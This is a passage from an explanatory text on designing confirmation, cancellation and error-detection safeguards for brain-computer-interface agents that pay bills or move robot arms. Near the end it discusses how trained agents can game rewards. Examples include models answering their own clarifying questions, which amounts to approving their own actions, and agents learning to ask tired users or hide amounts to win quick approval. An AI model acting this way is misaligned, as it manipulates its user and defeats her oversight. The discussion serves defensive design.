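Confirmation also matters more as the robot makes more of the choices. In NOIR 2.0, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, can propose the next object and action after one demonstration of a task. Its proposals were correct 83% of the time. This spares the user the slow decoding, but only her answer to each proposal keeps the robot from acting on the 17% that are wrong.

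The meaning of the signal is as important as its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe a clench as a negative response. If a clench means "no" and doing nothing means "yes", the system will treat a sleeping user as approving every action. For a payment, the clench should mean "yes". Even then, chewing, yawning or gritting the teeth could be mistaken for a clench and approve the payment. The NOIR participants sat still in an isolated room, which hides this problem.

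Some people cannot move their jaw reliably but can still move their eyes slightly. One family treated any visible eye movement as "yes" and no movement as "no". This is a sensible rule for approving payments because a user who is asleep will not approve one. It is worse for ordinary questions because "no" looks the same as not having heard the question.

A BCI can also take the place of Jacob's hand. Candrea and colleagues describe earlier work in which people with electrodes in a blood vessel pointed at letters with their eyes and selected them by attempting a foot movement. They typed 14 to 18 characters a minute. When participants used the implant without eye tracking to choose among five targets, accuracy was 97.4% with a 2.5-second delay but only about 82% with a 0.9-second delay. A delay of a few seconds is easy to accept when confirming a bank transfer, though it is a nuisance when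 typing.

With a speech implant, the obvious choice is for the user to give the command by attempted speech and confirm it by gaze. Inner speech can then trigger an unintended request but can't confirm it.

### Answering by brain signal alone

People who are completely locked in cannot communicate through any movement, even of the eyes, so any confirmation has to come from brain signals. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence, from the man whose family had read his eye movements. He was diagnosed with a form of ALS in 2015 and used an eye tracker for about a year, until he could no longer hold his gaze steady. His relatives then watched his eyes for answers, and later a computer detected the movements electrically. By February 2019 that signal was too weak to use.

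Surgeons implanted two grids of 64 electrodes in his motor areas the following month. For almost three months the researchers tried and failed to decode attempted movements. They then turned the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone and asked him to change its pitch. He learned to raise it for "yes" and lower it for "no", usually holding it there for half a second. He used these two answers to choose from letters that a synthetic voice read out to him.

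In 5,700 practice trials before spelling sessions, the man matched a high or low target tone 86.6% of the time. His median accuracy in the last practice session before spelling was 90%, but it fell below 80% in 17% of these sessions and was 50% in the worst, the same as guessing.

The team usually let him spell only after he had matched at least 80% of the tones, but he produced intelligible text on just 44 of the 107 days when he tried. His accuracy with the tones was only weakly related to whether the text made sense. So good control of the signal is limited evidence that the answer a person gives a few minutes later is the one they meant.

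On his good days he could express detailed wishes at about one character a minute. He asked for his head to be kept straight and for more gel on his eyes, and he told his son that he loved him. He also asked for goulash soup and a beer, which had to go through his feeding tube.

People with less severe paralysis can use other brain responses to sound. Kleih, Herweg and colleagues (2015), in *The WIN-speller*, tested a speller based on the brain's response to spoken words. Three of four users with motor impairments averaged at least 80% accuracy, and the fourth could not communicate with it.

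Making a brain-signal check stricter also makes it reject more genuine commands. In *Brain-Prompt Injection*, Tai (2026) tuned a confirmation to accept few false commands, but it also refused most genuine ones. Its guarantee no longer holds if anyone can tamper with the confirming signal.

### Medical decisions

Carers need little proof of what a patient means before acting on requests about posture, food or eye gel, because the patient can ask again if a carer misunderstands. A decision to have an operation or stop treatment requires much more proof.

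The strongest evidence that the man wanted the implant came from before the surgery, when he could still communicate with eye movements and agreed to the operation. Two doctors then visited him at home and discussed his wishes at length with his wife and sister, who gave written permission as his legal representatives. A family court judge reviewed the documents and visited him before allowing the operation.

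If a decision can't wait and the patient can communicate only through brain signals, the questioner first has to check that the answers are being decoded reliably in that session. The simplest way is to ask questions with known answers, such as whether he has a son. Random answers to ten yes-or-no questions would be right at least nine times in only about 1% of such tests. The questioner should then ask the important question in both forms ("Do you want the operation?" and "Do you want to refuse the operation?"), so that a decoder biased towards "yes" gives contradictory answers. Someone should repeat the procedure on other days, without relatives or doctors prompting the answers.

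Consistent answers under these conditions would be good evidence that the patient is expressing a preference, but they wouldn't establish that he understands the decision. Doctors would have to assess that separately, through a channel that is barely adequate for this. A sentence he spells himself is more informative than a "yes" to someone else's question, because noise is very unlikely to produce a clear statement about an operation. Spelled messages may still need interpretation. Three of the researchers rated his messages, and they accepted misspelled or incomplete phrases when the family or the experimenter could agree on the meaning.

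The best practical protection is to ask early, so that a person who is losing eye control can record their wishes about future treatment while they still have a dependable way to confirm them.

### The arithmetic of asking twice

Asking the same question again seems an easy way to make a weak confirmation stronger. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2, \qquad P(\text{disagree}) = 2e(1-e), \qquad P(\text{both right}) = (1-e)^2$$

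When e is 10%, both answers are wrong 1% of the time, exactly one is wrong 18%, and both are right 81%. An agent that pays only after two "yes" answers would let through 1% of unwanted payments instead of 10%, but it would also block 19% of the payments the user wanted.

If her two answers disagree, she could answer a third time and go with the majority. This would take 2.18 questions on average, and the final answer would be wrong 2.8% of the time. That is a reasonable compromise for choosing a television channel, but for a payment it is safer to treat any disagreement as "no" and let her start again later.

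This depends on the two answers being independent, which is unlikely when both come through the same decoder. In Candrea's study, the click detector suddenly began to miss many more attempts on day 118 because the signal had weakened at several electrodes. The researchers found no fault in the equipment and no change in the man's health. If he had been asked twice that day, both answers would have relied on the same weakened signal. A user who is too tired to produce a clear "no" will probably still be tired ten seconds later. A language model that turns "fifteen" into "fifty" may do it again when the user repeats the sentence.

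Suppose the decoder is wrong 5% of the time in eight sessions out of nine and is guessing in the ninth. Its average error rate is still 10%, but the results of asking twice are quite different:

| How the errors arise | Both wrong | Disagree | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Mostly in one bad session out of nine | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| The same error every time | 10% | 0% | 90% |

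With bad sessions, two wrong answers in a row are three times as common as they would be if errors were independent, and 93% of these double errors occur in the one session in nine when the decoder is guessing. Each additional question helps less than the one before. Three wrong answers in a row happen 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% if errors were independent.

The table also shows why agreement can be misleading. If the same error recurs every time, the two answers never disagree, and a developer might conclude that the confirmation was excellent. Only a comparison with what the user actually wanted can distinguish a very good decoder from one that repeats its mistakes.

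Confirming through a different channel makes it less likely that a bad session with the brain decoder will make both answers wrong. If the user gives one answer by brain signal and the other by gaze, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. Even a separate channel that was wrong 30% of the time would let through no more unwanted payments than asking the brain decoder twice, though it would block more wanted ones, about 37% compared with 17%.

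A confirmation signal is rarely completely independent of the brain signal it checks. Fatigue affects the eyes as well as the brain signal, and a misleading screen will mislead the user whichever signal she answers with. The two signals may also share equipment. NOIR, for example, appears to record jaw muscle activity through the same cap as brain activity, so a loose cap could corrupt both. When the user has only one channel, asking again after an hour is likely to help more than asking again immediately.

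### What the prompt should show

The confirmation prompt should describe what the agent is about to do instead of repeating the user's decoded words, because she can only judge what she is shown. A prompt such as "Pay £84 to the electricity company for the March bill, today, from your current account" lets her notice if the agent has picked the bill she is disputing. She can also catch a wrongly decoded amount, because the prompt shows what she is about to pay.

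For a message, the prompt should show the recipient and the full text. For a deletion, it should show which files will be deleted and whether a copy exists. For a robot arm movement, it should show what the arm will pick up and where it will take it. The prompt should also state how long after confirming the user can still cancel.

When one detail of a decoded command is uncertain, the screen can offer the possible values as choices. If the brain signal points to "fifteen" but the language model rates "fifty" as more likely, the screen could offer "£15", "£50" and "Neither", which forces the user to look at the number. Answering "yes" to "Pay Anna £50?" takes less effort but is easier to do out of habit. The extra option slows scanning, so it is worth using only when the decoder rates two amounts as about equally likely.

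The system should ignore any answer that arrives before the user could have read the details. For a dozen words, that means roughly the first three seconds. If a voice reads the prompt aloud, the system should wait until it has finished, so that the decoder doesn't mistake the words the user hears for an answer. In Chaudhary's speller, the participant likewise heard an option first and then had a separate period to respond.

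If the agent gets no clear answer from the user, it should do nothing irreversible. She may have fallen asleep, the eye tracker may have lost her eyes, or a carer may be standing in front of the screen. A payment, for example, can stay as a draft until she next uses the system. She will sometimes be charged a late fee as a result, but for bills she always pays, giving permission in advance is safer than having the agent treat her silence as a "yes".

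## Cancelling and undoing after the command

Even a good confirmation lets some unwanted actions through, and a user can change her mind after answering. Someone who pays by pressing a button can hold back her finger until almost the last moment, because the movement takes time. A system that acts directly on brain activity may remove that chance.

### The last moment to stop a movement

A second or more before a voluntary movement, a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential builds up over the brain's movement areas. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still cancel the movement after this buildup has begun. A review by the same research group, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer.

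Ten people watched a light on a screen and chose when to press a button on the floor with a foot. Pressing while the light was green won a point, and pressing after it had turned red lost one. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers used EEG from this stage to train a classifier to recognise the brain activity that came before a press. In later stages, the computer turned the light red whenever the classifier predicted a press. The share of trials that people won fell from about two thirds to one third.

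Sensors on the calf showed when the muscle became active. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, people hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button.

When a participant didn't move after an early red light, the classifier might have wrongly predicted a press. As a check, the computer recorded its prediction in 40% of trials without changing the light. Many of those predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a real movement. The EEG also showed a separate sign of preparation in some of the trials without movement, so at least some people had probably cancelled a press they were about to make.

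The limit varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds. People can also stop a movement after the muscles have begun to respond. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, ten people tried to hold back a key press when a stop signal appeared. In about half of the successful stops, the finger muscles had already become active.

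None of these people was using a BCI to give commands. The duel shows that a computer can detect preparation for a movement while the person can still cancel it. A BCI that treated this preparation as a command could therefore act too early, as Nancy Smith's piano sometimes did. The Berlin group warns against triggering critical actions this way because acting sooner leaves the user less time to reconsider.

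The 200-millisecond limit doesn't carry over to a paralysed user, who may have no muscle activity to measure it from. The participants also stopped in response to a light, not because they had changed their minds, and they risked losing only a point. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential seemed to be absent before more deliberate choices, which presumably include many payments.

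The danger is greatest for clicks, because a user can't stop one halfway. At Harrell's average speed at home, "Pay the electricity bill" takes about four seconds to say, so a user with a speech implant can stop partway through if the agent waits for the whole sentence. After the last word, she can cancel only during whatever delay the designers have provided.

### The call for a veto

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Science* that every semi-autonomous device controlled by brain signals should include some form of veto, such as an override that the user triggers with a deliberate eye movement. They added that whether such a device is safe, ethical and legal to use depends partly on how reliable the veto signal is.

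A veto may also shift responsibility to the user. Clausen and colleagues suggest that someone who fails to use it could be liable for an injury, much like a driver who fails to brake. But brakes almost always work, while a decoder can miss a user's attempt to stop a robot arm. It would then look as if she never objected, even though she tried to stop it.

They suggest that a device could continuously record how the system is working, to help distinguish malfunction from misuse. They acknowledge that this invades privacy and arguably discriminates against people with a BCI, since others don't have to accept such surveillance. A log of decoded commands would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't include a veto the decoder missed. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the raw brain signals only from the seconds around each irreversible action.

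### Preparing, showing and waiting

An agent can restore the late chance to stop by carrying out a task in stages. To pay the electricity bill, it finds the invoice, fills in the payment form and shows the woman the result. It then waits for a set time before submitting the payment, so she can cancel without having a payment to reverse.

The system should ask for confirmation before a high-stakes action and still wait afterward. It can use the wait alone for lower-stakes actions that don't justify a question under the cost rule.

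A user needs enough time to read the details and make several attempts to cancel. If reading takes $t_r$ seconds, each attempt takes $t_c$ seconds and the system detects an attempt with probability q, then allowing n attempts requires

$$T = t_r + n\,t_c, \qquad P(\text{all attempts missed}) = (1-q)^n$$

Suppose the woman needs six seconds to notice and read the details, and each attempt to cancel takes five seconds and works 80% of the time. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.8%, so the wait should be 21 seconds. If each attempt works only half the time, she needs seven attempts, and a wait of 41 seconds, to reach about the same failure rate. A ten-second countdown would end before she could complete one attempt.

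As with asking twice, the failures may not be independent. If her cancel signal doesn't work in one session out of ten, even an hour's wait will leave at least 10% of her cancellations undetected. The system should ask her to produce the signal at the start of each session. If it can't detect the signal, it should not rely on a countdown.

The detector can use a looser setting for cancelling than for confirming, because a false cancellation usually just leaves a draft, which is irritating but far less harmful than an accidental payment. The loosest click setting in Candrea's study detected 97.8% of attempts, with about six false clicks an hour. At that rate, the chance of an accidental cancellation during a 21-second wait is about 3.5%.

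Some actions can be delayed much longer with little downside. The agent can schedule a bill payment for the next morning, which gives the woman hours to notice a mistake. A robot arm carrying a hot drink can pause well away from her face, but once it moves closer she needs a stop signal that works immediately.

If she does nothing during the wait, that is only weak evidence that she agrees. Suppose she wants 97% of the payments the agent prepares. She notices 70% of the unwanted ones, and the system detects 80% of her attempts to cancel them, so she stops 56% of unwanted payments. If she also accidentally cancels 3% of the wanted ones, about 1.4% of the payments that go ahead are unwanted. If the agent instead required a "yes" before each payment, and that answer was wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the figure would be about 0.16%.

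### Undoing and making amends

A true undo brings back the previous state, as when an agent restores a file from the bin or deletes a scheduled payment. A refund request is a compensating action, a new action that tries to make up for the first. The refund may take weeks, and the payee can refuse it.

This distinction matters when an agent tries to fix mistakes automatically. The user can delete a wrongly restored file again, but if the agent wrongly asks the electricity company for a refund, the company may treat a bill the user meant to pay as disputed. An agent can therefore perform a true undo on fairly weak evidence of a mistake, but it should treat a compensating action as a new action that may need its own confirmation. The interface should show "Undo" only for actions the agent can reverse.

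The user also needs a way to request an undo. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* points out that a "backspace" command sent through the main BCI can be decoded wrongly, like any other command. Reserving one imagined movement for "undo" leaves fewer for other commands.

### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a brain response that occurs when a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. It requires no deliberate effort, so a system that detected it reliably could respond to a mistake without waiting for a command.

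*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of research on these responses. People produce them after pressing the wrong key, watching someone else make a mistake, or seeing a BCI misinterpret their intent. The responses seem to occur when an outcome differs from what the person expected, so a correct but unusually high electricity bill might evoke one too.

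After a person's own slip, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips within about 50 to 100 milliseconds and then rises. If a BCI makes the mistake, the response begins only after the person sees the result. The voltage then typically peaks about 200 milliseconds after the result appears, dips at about 250 and reaches a larger peak at about 320. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* reports similar times of 200, 252 and 348 milliseconds.

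To detect the response, the system usually takes a short stretch of EEG that starts when the result appears. A classifier compares it with examples recorded after correct and incorrect results. The start time must exactly match the moment the user saw the result, because even a small timing error can shift the peaks away from their positions in the examples.

In an early live test with two people, the system moved a cursor back whenever it detected an error response. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, the detector was right about 80% of the time, and errors in cursor movement fell from about 30% to under 9%. But if it was equally accurate for correct and incorrect steps, it would also have reversed a fifth of the correct ones, bringing the total to about 38% of all steps. That is acceptable for a cursor, since the user can repeat a step.

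### From robot arms to implants

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used the error response to redirect a robot arm. A light showed the person which of two objects was the right one, and the robot began to reach for one of them. A switch under the arm recorded when it began to move. The system analysed the next 800 milliseconds of EEG and, if it detected an error response, sent the arm to the other object.

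The analysis included four people's results from the live sessions. When the researchers later reanalysed the recordings with better settings, accuracy was 64%, compared with 56% for chance. The live results were worse, and because the robot was programmed to make the right first choice 70% of the time, it would have done better without the brain signals.

When the robot misinterpreted the person's reaction and made the wrong final choice, the person often produced a second error response that was stronger and more useful than the first. In the recordings, accuracy was 74% for these second responses, and 87% when the robot had started towards the right object and then switched. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues did not use the second response to correct the robot live. An agent that visibly pauses might get similar information from the user's reaction.

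Electrodes inside the brain gave better results. In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) studied two people who selected targets and typed using implants in the hand area of motor cortex. The researchers could detect 70% to 85% of wrong selections from the neural activity, while misclassifying 0% to 3% of correct ones. They worked with recordings, so the system did not undo any selections during use.

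Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 articles on robots and found average EEG detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%, all in laboratories. The error-related potential was weaker in one study when people were also doing mental arithmetic, and in another when they were bored. People who supervise a mostly reliable agent all day are likely to be bored, so their responses may be weaker too.

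In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reported accuracies of 82% to 91% for 12 healthy adults who watched an agent move through a maze and pressed a button when they noticed a wrong turn. The researchers aligned the EEG to the button press for reported errors, but to the agent's arrival at a junction for the other trials, so the classifier may have partly detected the press, which a paralysed user could not make.

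The 91% result also came from a condition in which a tone and a vibration indicated whether the agent had made a mistake. A real agent that could detect its own mistakes would not need the user's brain signals to identify them. Accuracy was 82% with only the picture on the screen.

*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most practical recent test. Three people with spinal cord injuries controlled a cursor through implants in motor cortex. When a classifier detected that the cursor was going off course, the system cut its speed to 30% instead of stopping or reversing it. One participant improved on every measure. Another reached more targets but did not move the cursor any straighter, and the third already had nearly perfect control. All three found the task easier.

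Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm, because a false alarm delays the user only slightly. The method also helped two participants in more complex tasks, one dragging targets across a screen and the other holding a virtual robot arm steady, although the classifier had been trained only on the simple task. But the classifier needed recalibration every day, and it detected movement away from a target, so it might miss a cursor moving straight towards the wrong "Pay" button.

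### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an agent gets 3% of its actions wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also raises an alarm after 10% of correct actions. In 1,000 actions, there are then 24 true alarms and 97 false ones. The probability that an alarm signals a real error is

$$\frac{0.03\times0.80}{0.03\times0.80+0.97\times0.10}\approx 20\%$$

Laboratory tests can make the same detector look much better. In most of the robot studies, researchers programmed mistakes into 20% to 35% of trials. If 30% of actions were wrong, 77% of alarms would be correct.

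An agent that automatically reversed its action after every alarm would undo four correct actions for every wrong one. Pausing to ask the user works better. The table assumes that the agent shows each action before committing it, and that the user's answer is wrong 5% of the time, whether the action is correct or not.

| What the agent does | Wrong actions that stand | Wanted actions stopped or reversed | Questions per 1,000 actions |
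|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores alarms | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the action after every alarm | 6 | 97 | 0 |
| Pauses and asks after every alarm | About 7 | About 5 | 121 |
| Asks about every action | About 2 | About 49 | 1,000 |

Pausing to ask stops almost as many wrong actions as automatic reversal and interferes with far fewer wanted ones. Asking every time lets the fewest errors through, so it is the better choice for a large payment. The detector is most useful for the many smaller actions that the agent would otherwise carry out without asking.

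Reducing false alarms makes automatic reversal more plausible. About 45% of alarms would be correct at a 3% false-alarm rate, the upper end of Even-Chen's range, and about 71% at a 1% rate. That might justify automatically undoing a typed letter, but not requesting a refund.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues that treating error responses as yes-or-no triggers discards much of the information in the EEG. If the detector instead gives the agent a probability, the agent could extend the countdown by a few seconds after a weak response and ask the user a question after a strong one.

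### Mistakes the user does not notice

The error response depends largely on the person noticing the error. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, had people steer a cursor with a joystick while the computer sometimes rotated the cursor's path. One group of 16 people missed about 63% of three-degree rotations and 21% of six-degree ones. The later, positive part of the response was three to four times as large when they noticed a rotation as when they missed it.

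Decoding "fifteen" as "fifty" is an error of this kind that is easy to miss. If the woman glances at the payment and thinks it looks right, her brain may produce little or no error response. The detector and the confirmation would then both fail, because they both depend on her noticing the wrong amount.

An agent that works out of sight makes this worse. If it pays the wrong bill and shows only "Done", nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. She may discover it days later on a bank statement, when the system is no longer monitoring for a response and the payment has gone through.

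The agent has to show the user the details of an action before committing it, so that the detector can pick up a response to any error. It could present the payee, amount and date one at a time, about a second apart, so that the system can tell which detail evoked a response. Each should appear suddenly. In visual search experiments described by the Berlin group, classifiers were worse at recognising EEG responses when items faded in or moved than when they popped up. Those experiments tested whether people had found a target, not whether they had noticed an error, but uncertain timing would cause the same difficulty in detecting errors.

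Even then, the woman may not be looking. An eye tracker, if available, can check whether she looked at the amount. If she didn't, the absence of an error response is no evidence that the amount is right, and the payment should stay a draft.

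## Training and testing the safeguards

Developers must use recorded data to set the thresholds for every gate, confirmation and cancel signal. Most BCI recordings are poorly suited to this because researchers usually record people carrying out commands on cue. To set a gate's thresholds, developers also need recordings from the rest of the day, when the user wants nothing from the agent.

### Recording the idle state

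Quiet rest is the easiest idle state to record but the least useful. Liu and colleagues, for example, took their rest data from the gaps between trials, when people were presumably waiting for the next cue. Developers need many hours of recordings from ordinary activity, as well as the cases most likely to cause the gate to make errors.

| Idle activity | Example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
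| Reading | She silently reads "Pay this bill today" on a letter | Reading a word and trying to say it produce similar activity |
| Hearing | Her carer says the unlock phrase | So do hearing a word and trying to say it |
| Rehearsing | She practises a request she plans to make later | Only the decision to send it is missing |
| Remembering | She thinks back to yesterday's payment | The words may be the same as yesterday's |
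| Arguing with herself | "I'll just pay it. No, the amount is wrong." | A complete command comes before its withdrawal |
| Checking | She studies a payment screen before deciding | Attention and planning can resemble a command |
| Being drowsy | She dozes off with the system on | The signal changes, and she cannot object |

The proportions of command and idle data used in training also affect the gate's probabilities. Suppose developers train a gate on equal amounts of each, but in daily life the user is idle 1,000 times as often as she is giving a command. When the gate gives a 99% probability of a command, the odds are 99 to 1 under the training proportions but 99 to 1,000 in daily life, which is a probability of about 9%. Developers can correct for this after training if they know roughly how often the user gives commands.

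Developers can also find hard cases for training by running the gate on long idle recordings and collecting the moments when it wrongly fires. They can't then use the same recordings for testing.

### Finding out what the user meant

Each recording needs a label for whether the user meant it as a command, which only she knows. She lies still whether she is trying to say "Pay the bill" or just thinking about it, so an observer can't tell the difference.

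In a cued trial, the researchers tell the participant what to do and when, so the instruction provides the label. This is quick and fairly reliable, but rehearsing a sentence on request for ten seconds may differ from lying awake worrying about a bill. She may also not follow the cue, for example by silently saying a word she was supposed to picture.

To label ordinary idle time, the user could declare in advance that she will give no commands for the next hour. If the gate makes eight decisions a second, this labels 28,800 of them. She can spend the hour reading, talking or listening to the radio, as long as she has another way to call for help.

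Once the system is in use, the user can correct it immediately by selecting "I didn't ask for that". These corrections are valuable training labels because they come from real life, but they cover only moments when the system responded, since a missed command leaves nothing on the screen to correct. A gate that kept learning from these corrections alone would become stricter and stricter, because each one teaches it to reject more. Repeated commands can partly offset this. If the system does nothing and she successfully asks for her audiobook a few seconds later, the earlier activity was probably a missed command.

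Developers also shouldn't label a command as deliberate just because she didn't correct it.

She could also review the day's commands each evening. She will probably remember whether she wanted to pay Anna, but she may not know whether a burst of activity at 11.42 was a thought or an attempt to speak. The review therefore works better for actions than for near misses, and it needs a "don't know" option to keep guesses out of the training data.

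### Simulated users

An agent learning by trial and error when to ask for confirmation would make far too many mistakes to be trained with real money. Developers can train it with a simulated user instead.

Each round begins with an intention hidden from the agent, such as paying the March electricity bill. In most rounds the intention should be to do nothing. An error model converts the intention into the output a real decoder might produce, and the agent acts, asks the user or does nothing. If it asks, the simulated user's answer passes through a second error model, because a real user's "yes" also has to be decoded. The program then compares the result with the hidden intention and calculates the reward.

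For a small set of commands, the error model can be a confusion matrix, a table of how often each intended command produces each output. An ordinary confusion matrix has no row for the idle state, so developers have to add one. The figures here are invented:

| What the user meant | Output "Pay the rent" | Output "Play the rest" | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay the rent" | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| "Play the rest" | 5% | 88% | 7% |
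| Nothing, per idle minute | 0.001% | 0.001% | 99.998% |

Suppose that in one month she pays the rent once, resumes her audiobook 30 times and is awake but idle for about 28,800 minutes. On average, the decoder then outputs "Pay the rent" 0.9 times from real requests, 1.5 times from misread audiobook requests and 0.3 times from idle time. Only about one in three of these outputs is real, even though the decoder gets 90% of rent commands right. An agent trained with this simulated user therefore has good reason to ask before paying.

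Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used confusion matrices in this way to simulate a robot that has to work out which of several targets the user wants. They measured regret, which is how much farther the robot was from the right target than a robot that knew the target from the start, added up over time. Five invented decoders were each right 50% of the time with four targets, yet total regret over 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. The difference depended on whether the decoder's outputs could eventually separate every pair of targets, because repetition can't distinguish two intentions that always produce the same pattern of outputs.

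In an example with real EEG, two decoders for the same person each got 20 of 57 trials right in validation, but regret on later data was 11.3 with one and 108.8 with the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their accuracies on the later data also differed, at 48% and 35%. Much of the difference in regret may simply reflect that 57 trials were too few to show which decoder was better.

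The simulation assumes that errors are independent and that the confusion matrix never changes. An agent trained under those assumptions would rely too much on asking twice. A more realistic simulated user would have good and bad sessions, each with its own matrix, and would sometimes repeat the same error.

A speech decoder can output too many different sentences to list in a table, so developers could instead replay recorded brain activity through the real decoder and language model. The agent would then receive the errors those systems make, along with their confidence scores.

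Other researchers have simulated BCI users for movement. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) fits a model of EEG decoder noise to 798 cursor paths that people had steered. The fitted noise was about 3.2% of the path length, and the researchers tested their system with noise from 1.5% to 5%. Testing across a range is sensible because an agent trained on one exact error rate may fail when the real rate differs. *Learning Residual Kinematic Corrections for Continuous Neural Decoding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains on recorded decoder output from each person's first session and tests on the later sessions. Both systems help steer movements but do not decide when to ask the user a question.

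### Rewarding the right questions

The reward can use the costs from the earlier rule for deciding when to ask:

$$R = -(W\,n_{\text{unwanted}} + M\,n_{\text{blocked}} + a\,n_{\text{questions}})$$

The three counts are unwanted actions carried out, wanted actions blocked and questions asked. In the electricity bill example, W was 1,000 points, M was 60 and a was 8.

Several groups have trained language models to ask questions, but all of them used text rather than a BCI. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used questions about financial tables, and some of the questions left out a detail such as the year. A second language model played the user and knew the missing detail.

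Their reward has three parts. The model scores for a correct final answer. It also scores for a useful question, measured by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{without reply})$$

A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the standard doesn't change during training. Finally, the model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. It gets 0 for not asking about a clear request.

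| Method | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Answer score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompted to decide for itself | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Trained with the full reward | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Full reward without the 0.3 bonus and penalties | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
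| Full reward without the information gain | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |

Training clearly worked better than prompting. The prompted model asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about 61% of the trained model's questions would concern clear requests. Someone typing on a keyboard might not mind these questions, but answering each one takes a BCI user real effort.

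In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles shop orders and airline bookings. The agent's average success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%, and the trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The gain in success rate is modest, amounting to one or two more successes on the 50 airline tasks, which were unlike anything in training.

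When Deng and colleagues had a language model judge the quality of the questions instead, average success fell to 13.2%, even though the judge presumably rated the questions highly. *SpeakRL* (2025) also uses a language model as judge and reports better task success with shorter conversations, so this kind of reward can work. Deng and colleagues' result is still a reason to score questions by what happens after they are asked.

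In the simulations by Li and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, the user always has a real goal, and the agent only has to find out what it is. An agent trained that way might respond to a false activation, when the user has asked for nothing, by asking which bill to pay. Developers of a BCI agent would have to include many rounds in which the right outcome is no action.

Another difference is that the agent uses a tool and sees the result before Deng and colleagues' model decides whether to ask the user. This works when a search returns nothing, but it is too late once a payment has gone through.

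### How training goes wrong

An agent may learn never to ask for confirmation because the harm that asking prevents is too rare to appear in training. Suppose one request in 10,000 would lead to an unwanted transfer that loses 200,000 points. Acting without asking then loses an average of 20 points per request, while asking loses about 12 if the confirmation is wrong 5% of the time. But there is an 82% chance that the transfer never happens in 2,000 training rounds, in which case the agent learns only that asking loses points. Developers can include such cases in training more often than they really occur, and give each one less weight to correct for the difference.

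If the penalty for asking questions is too small, the agent will ask about everything. The penalty should also depend on how the user answers. A click might take two seconds and a spelled sentence two minutes, so a single penalty for all questions would lead the agent to ask too many that need spelled answers.

Training can also fail, more subtly, when simulated users are too helpful. Deng and colleagues warn that if the simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to a vague question, the model can earn the reward without learning to ask properly. They used a stricter simulated user who gives details only in reply to a specific, relevant question. For a BCI, the simulated user should be even more restricted. One who replies "No, the March bill, £84" is no use for training an agent whose real user can only answer yes or no.

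Li and colleagues found that some models asked the user a question and then supplied a plausible answer themselves. This produces a wrong number when the task is a question about a table, but in a payment the agent would be approving its own request. The safest remedy is to keep the confirmation outside the agent's control, so that nothing the agent writes can count as the user's "yes".

The agent may also learn that the user agrees to everything. If the program counts every approved payment as wanted, a simulated user who always says yes makes every payment look correct. Developers can prevent this by calculating the reward from the user's hidden intention, but the agent may then learn to stop asking questions. This would be correct under the cost rule, because asking a user who approves everything loses more points than acting at once. Developers therefore need simulated users who catch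 a realistic share of errors, which they can measure by testing real users.

The same problem can develop after training if the agent keeps adapting to its user. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) calls this neuroadaptive overfitting. The system gets better at a short-term measure, such as how quickly the user accepts its suggestions, while serving her goals less well. An agent rewarded for quick approval might learn to ask late in the evening, when she is tired, or to show "Pay as usual?" instead of the amount. Nagarajan presents no experiment, but the danger is plausible because acceptance is much easier to record than intention.

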